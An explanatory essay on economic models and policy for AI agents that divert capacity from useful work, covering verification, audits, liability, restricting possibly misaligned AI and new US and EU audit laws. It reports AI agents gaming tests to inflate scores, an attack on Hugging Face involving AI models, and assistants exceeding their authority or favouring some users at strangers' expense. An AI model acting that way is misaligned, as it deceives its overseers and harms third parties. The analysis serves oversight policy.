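
A disaster can also temporarily reduce the risk of another. In a version of the model where households save to buy more AI capacity, a 20 per cent loss of income leaves them with 20 per cent less capacity in the next period. Useful capacity is then scarcer and more valuable, so agents divert less, and the chance of another disaster falls from 4.9 to 3 per cent. People get this protection only after suffering the first loss, and the risk rises again as households rebuild.

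### Estimates from AI models

Pinter asked four AI models, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for plausible values. He told them to imagine 10,000 software firms using AI agents for a year, and to estimate how much capacity the agents would divert, how likely a shared disaster would be if they diverted 10 per cent of it, and how much income would remain afterwards. Each model gave three sets of answers.

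Each of the twelve sets of central estimates led to a single equilibrium. Across the twelve, agents diverted between 1 and 6.6 per cent of capacity, and the chance of a disaster was between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. The shared risk raised diversion by no more than 0.13 percentage points. These low figures offer only limited reassurance, because the AI models had already estimated that agents would divert little without any shared risk, and the calculation adds only the effect of that risk.

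The models' answers also differed on what counted as diversion. Some were about an agent that manipulates tests inside its own firm, and others were about an agent that interferes with systems shared by many firms. Only the second kind resembles the attack on Hugging Face. Of 36 further scenarios from the models, two implied disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 per cent. Pinter could also produce three equilibria by combining values within the ranges one model gave, although no model had proposed that combination. The models that supplied these guesses are also the same kind of system as the agents in question.

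### Too much AI capacity, or too little

Owners in the model decide how much AI capacity to install by comparing its cost with the profit they expect. They allow for diversion by their own agents but ignore how their purchases affect everyone else. When all owners install more, they bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion raises the shared risk, which encourages still more diversion and makes it more likely that everyone will lose income.

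With a single industry, owners therefore install too much capacity at any stable equilibrium where agents divert some of it. In one of Pinter's examples, they install 1 unit, although people would be best off with 0.86. Better information would not change this, because the owners already know what their agents value and no single owner can noticeably reduce the shared risk by buying less. If firms hire their workers before the agents allocate capacity, owners take proper account of wages, but they still install too much because of the risk.

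With two industries, owners may install too little capacity in one of them. Suppose one industry makes software, the other makes devices, and people need both. If device makers install more capacity, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises. The software firms' agents then have more reason to write useful software. The device makers ignore this benefit because it goes to others.

Pinter constructs an example in which agents in one industry divert 61 per cent of their capacity and agents in the other divert 0.25 per cent. Adding capacity in the second industry reduces total diversion and makes people better off. He then tries 27 combinations of how much the agents in each industry value their scores. A small expansion of the second industry helps people in 25 combinations but reduces total diversion in only 14. In the other 11, the gain in useful production outweighs the extra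 risk. The benefit disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other, because scarcity then raises the price too little.

A charge on AI capacity could therefore help or harm, depending on which industry pays it. In the main example, a small charge on the industry with high diversion makes people better off, while the same charge on the other industry makes them worse off. An equal charge on both still helps, because the gain from the first exceeds the loss from the second. These results come from invented economies, and Pinter warns that anyone setting real charges would need precise estimates.

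The outcome also changes if one provider controls the agents of many firms. Some of the people harmed by diversion are then the provider's own customers, so its system has a reason to avoid a disaster that would reduce all their profits. But a system that values those firms' profits also benefits when diversion lowers their wage bills. More concentration can therefore raise or lower diversion, and either way the workers have no part in the choice.

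### What paid verification does

Owners may be able to pay for checks that make the diverted task less rewarding. For example, a software firm might use hidden tests so that an agent gets less credit for code that only appears to work. In Pinter's model, verification s reduces the weight the agent puts on its score from ψ to ψe^(−s), and each further reduction costs more.

More verification reduces diversion, but owners may already be spending enough on it, or even too much. If every firm adds checks, output grows and wages rise, so each owner earns less from the improvement than she expected when she considered only her own firm. Without a shared risk, people would be slightly better off if all owners spent a little less on verification. With a shared risk, verification also protects other firms, and this benefit may or may not be large enough to reverse that conclusion.

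A clearer gain comes from spending less on AI capacity and more on verification. In one example, owners verify enough to cut the weight on the score by 56 per cent, yet agents still divert about 37 per cent of capacity. If all owners moved a little money from capacity to verification, useful output would not fall, because better control would make up for the smaller capacity. Diversion and the chance of a disaster would decrease. No owner would gain by doing this alone, because each already divides her spending in the way that earns her the most.

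## What outside checks add to users' choice

Auditors, courts and regulators can act where users can't or won't. An auditor can find and publish what users don't see. A court or regulator can make a provider pay for harm to people who never chose its assistant. Testing before release can stop a system before anyone uses it. Companies buy some checks themselves, but in Pinter's model, owners ignore the benefits to other firms when they decide how much verification to buy.

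These checks address different failures. An audit won't stop users who know about a harm and are happy to impose it on others, and the right to sue does little for someone who never notices a loss.

### Audits of Brazilian mayors

Some of the clearest evidence on published audits comes from local elections in Brazil. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Teams of 10 to 15 auditors spent about ten days in each place examining accounts, inspecting construction projects and hearing complaints. The government then put a summary online and sent it to the media.

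Because of the lottery, some mayors faced an audit before the October 2004 elections and others afterwards. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared 205 first-term mayors from the earlier audits with 168 from the later ones. They counted the instances of rigged contracts, diverted money or inflated prices in each report. In one town, a firm charged 5 million reais for a road that should have cost about 1 million, and gave the mayor's family an apartment.

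On average, mayors audited before the election were re-elected only 3.6 percentage points less often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the effect of an audit depended on what the auditors found. When they reported before the election, about 53 per cent of mayors with no violations won another term, compared with about 20 per cent of those with three. When they reported afterwards, about 40 per cent had won, almost regardless of how many violations the auditors later found.

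Ferraz and Finan estimate that the audits cut the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points for mayors with two violations and almost 14 for those with three. This estimate excludes eleven towns with more than five violations. With those towns included, the effect of each extra violation is about half as large and could be due to chance.

Local radio made a large difference. Their estimates for all the towns imply these changes in the chance of re-election:

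| Violations found | No local radio station | One local radio station |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 points | +17 points |
| Three | −4 points | −16 points |

The lottery didn't decide which towns had a radio station, so some other difference between towns might explain the pattern. But the pattern remained when the researchers allowed for differences in literacy, income, inequality and population density.

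Voters may also have treated violations as a sign of incompetence rather than dishonesty. Ferraz and Finan think this less likely, partly because better-educated mayors had no fewer violations. Brazilians told Winters and Weitz-Shapiro's interviewers that they would reject a corrupt mayor if they knew about the corruption, and the real votes support this.

### What an audit of an assistant could change

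The Brazilian mayors lost votes when the news was worse than voters expected and gained them when it was better. If users already assume that shopping assistants take commissions, an audit that confirms this may change little. A clean report could still win customers for an honest provider, so such a provider has a reason to ask for an audit.

People must also hear the result of an outside check. Few are likely to read a long report on a developer's website. A short warning in the app store would reach more people when they are choosing an assistant, but it may not change their choice. The "Sponsored" labels that Salvi and colleagues tested helped readers recognise promoted books but did not clearly change which books they chose.

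A bigger difference is that the Brazilian violations left towns with less for their money, so most residents had reason to object. People whom an assistant favours at others' expense are more like the Spanish voters who overlooked their mayors' corruption when it benefited the town.

In the booking example, a competent favouring assistant is worth 12 to a group A user and a competent neutral one 10. Suppose an auditor publishes which assistants favour group A and which are neutral. If favouritism can harm only the assistant's own users, group B users will leave the favouring assistants and the harm will stop. But if favouring assistants take appointments from everyone in group B, B users can't escape the harm by leaving, and A users who care only about themselves will all move to favouring assistants. The share of A users with a favouring assistant then rises from 25 to 100 per cent, and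 the harm to group B becomes four times as large.

### Making someone pay for the harm

Publishing an audit can still help the people harmed if they can use it to claim compensation. California already has a general negligence rule that protects more than just customers. According to a California Legislature analysis, people are responsible for injuries they cause to others by failing to use ordinary care. The secretary-general whose plane was delayed by a stranger's assistant would not need to be a subscriber to bring a claim.

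Small losses are harder to recover. In the restaurant example, when an assistant holds a spare table, its user gains 1 and 99 other people lose a total of 3, or about 0.03 each. Nobody would sue over a loss that small, even if they could prove which assistant had held the table. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss.

If a court made the user or the provider pay the full 3, this would deter the practice as long as victims won more than a third of the time. A simple rule might work better. If restaurants charged more than 1 for a late cancellation, holding a spare table would no longer benefit the user, so she would prefer an assistant that didn't do it, even if she didn't care about the other diners. Liability and charges can therefore give users a reason to reject assistants that harm other people.

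But someone has to set the charge at roughly the right level. A very high charge would also punish people who cancel because they are ill. Pinter's examples include charges on AI capacity that make people worse off when applied to the wrong industry.

### Limiting an AI instead of dismissing it

A user who distrusts an assistant can drop it, but an organisation that deploys one can also restrict what it does. The June 2026 version of *Friend or Foe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Annie Liang, works out how to restrict an AI when nobody knows whether it is aligned. In the paper, an AI decides which patients get a risky treatment, and its goal is either to help them or to harm them. A treated patient counts as 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and an untreated patient counts as 0.

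The hospital has two controls. It can fix how many patients the AI treats, and it can limit how much the AI's information reveals about who will benefit. Suppose that 40 out of 90 patients would benefit, and that the hospital is cautious, giving the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case 3/8. These are the paper's own proportions, scaled up to 90 patients:

| What the hospital allows | Best case | Worst case | Weighted result |
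|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treat 40, with unlimited information | 40 | −40 | −10 |
| Treat 15, with limited information | 15 | −5 | 2.5 |

With unlimited information, a harmful AI can fill all 40 places with patients whom the treatment will hurt. Limited information may still let the AI identify patients who are certain to benefit, but at least a third of any group it can pick out must be patients who would benefit. A harmful AI therefore has to help 5 of the 15 patients it treats. The cautious hospital does better with this restricted AI than with no AI.

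Capping the number of treatments isn't enough by itself. Fudenberg and Liang show that with unlimited information, the hospital loses a point in the worst case for every point it gains in the best case. In the restricted example, it gains 15 points in the best case and could lose only 5 in the worst.

The hospital can most safely leave patients to the AI when their chance of benefiting is close to even. If only a tenth of patients over 75 would benefit, the hospital can't guarantee that more than a tenth of those the AI treats will benefit, which is little protection. As the hospital becomes more cautious, it therefore stops using the AI for these patients sooner than for a group in which 44 per cent would benefit.

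If clinics didn't tell a booking assistant which bank a patient used, it would be harder for the assistant to save the best times for one bank's customers, although it might guess the bank from other details. A clinic could also check what share of the good appointments each bank's customers got, which is easier than judging every booking.

Real assistants rarely fit the model's two extremes, since an assistant that favours some people helps them and harms others. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment to future work, along with what a hospital might learn by watching the AI over time. The restrictions also protect only the people whose interests the hospital considers. If it ignores harm to outsiders, it has no reason to design the restrictions to protect them.

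### What the law examines

An Illinois law, SB 315, will require yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers starting in 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California and New York have similar safety laws but don't require such audits. The law firm Akerman says the audits are meant to check whether developers follow their published safety plans. A developer that promised little could therefore pass more easily than one that promised a lot.

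SB 315 addresses harm to people other than users, but it concentrates on catastrophes. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* describes these as cases in which a system could contribute to mass casualties or to more than $1 billion of property damage. A bargaining agent that cheated a million strangers out of $100 each would cost them $100 million. Even if the law counted those losses as property damage, they would reach only a tenth of the threshold.

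The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report on its website and send it to the state, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Officials also receive information that users don't. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes reports of critical safety incidents, due within 72 hours, and confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from models that developers use internally. Required reports on internal use cover dangers that users' choice cannot, such as the attack on Hugging Face.

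The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law gives harmed people no right to sue under it. They would have to rely on other laws for compensation.

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), hiring one is voluntary and isn't a condition of releasing an AI system. The auditors' annual reports to the state must describe their methods, governance and funding, but needn't include what they found in any particular system, so users won't necessarily learn from them which assistant to avoid.

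An earlier draft of the law put more emphasis on people whom AI might hurt. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it would have required auditors to ensure heightened care to prevent personal injury and property damage. The final law calls for expertise in assessing risks without specifying whose risks count. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may consider an audit that followed the agency's standards, but a clean audit doesn't decide the case.

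A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. According to CIO Dive, the register comes with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. These standards could make audits more trustworthy, but they cover auditors' conduct rather than whom an assistant harms.

The European Commission has stronger powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Under the European Union's AI Act, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order the provider to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include serious effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

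This definition covers people who don't use the model and has no billion-dollar threshold, but the harm must be large and widespread. An assistant that takes a few appointments from strangers in one town is unlikely to qualify, although the same behavior in an assistant with a hundred million users might.

### Stopping a model before release

Developers can also remove a model themselves. For example, a company might cancel a planned release because it found in its own tests that the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

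A user might not object when an assistant exceeds its authority, because doing so may get the user a better result at someone else's expense. The company's tests can count this against the model even if a satisfied customer would overlook it.

Developers' own tests may not be enough. A company that has recently faced public criticism has a strong reason to cancel the release of a model that fails its tests, because another incident would do it further damage. A company under less scrutiny, or one losing customers to a rival, might release the same model. Even if a company cancels the release, it could still use the model internally.

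Even an imperfect test can reduce the share of assistants that favour one group, which users' choices didn't do in the booking example. A quarter of the assistants in that example favoured group A. Suppose a test stops 80 per cent of favouring assistants and wrongly stops 10 per cent of neutral ones, whatever their competence. Out of every 100 assistants, 5 favouring and 67.5 neutral ones would reach the market, so the favouring share would drop from 25 to about 7 per cent.

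The test would also make users a little less tolerant of losses. A group B user who leaves a competent favouring assistant would be more likely to get a neutral one next, so she would leave over any loss above about 3.2, down from 4. Tests and users' choice can therefore reinforce each other when the people harmed are users.

### The case against outside checks

Good checks are expensive. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR relied on a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator that depends on a company's generosity may find it harder to displease that company next time, though this doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong.

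Companies can also influence auditors by paying them. California lets designated auditors take money from the companies they assess, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. The working groups that advise on California's standards must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the technology well but whose employers will be affected by the standards.

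Brazil's government avoided part of this problem by paying its auditors well, hiring them through competitive examinations and sending them to places chosen by lottery. Ferraz and Finan found no sign that mayors with powerful allies got more favorable reports. A government could choose and pay the auditors of AI companies in the same way, though it would have to compete with those companies for staff.

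Audits can also protect large companies from competition, because much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A $2 million audit (an invented figure) costs 2 cents per user for a provider with 100 million users and $20 per user for one with 100,000. Illinois reduces this problem by applying its heavier duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that only a handful of models exceed the law's computing threshold today, although analysts expect about 30 to by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. But an exemption for small companies also covers any harmful assistants they sell.

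If checks drive providers out of the market, users may have less protection. For example, the two drug makers' biases would no longer cancel out if the cost of audits forced one of them to leave. A test that wrongly rejects too many neutral assistants could also make good replacements harder to find, which would help assistants that pass despite favouring some people to keep their customers.
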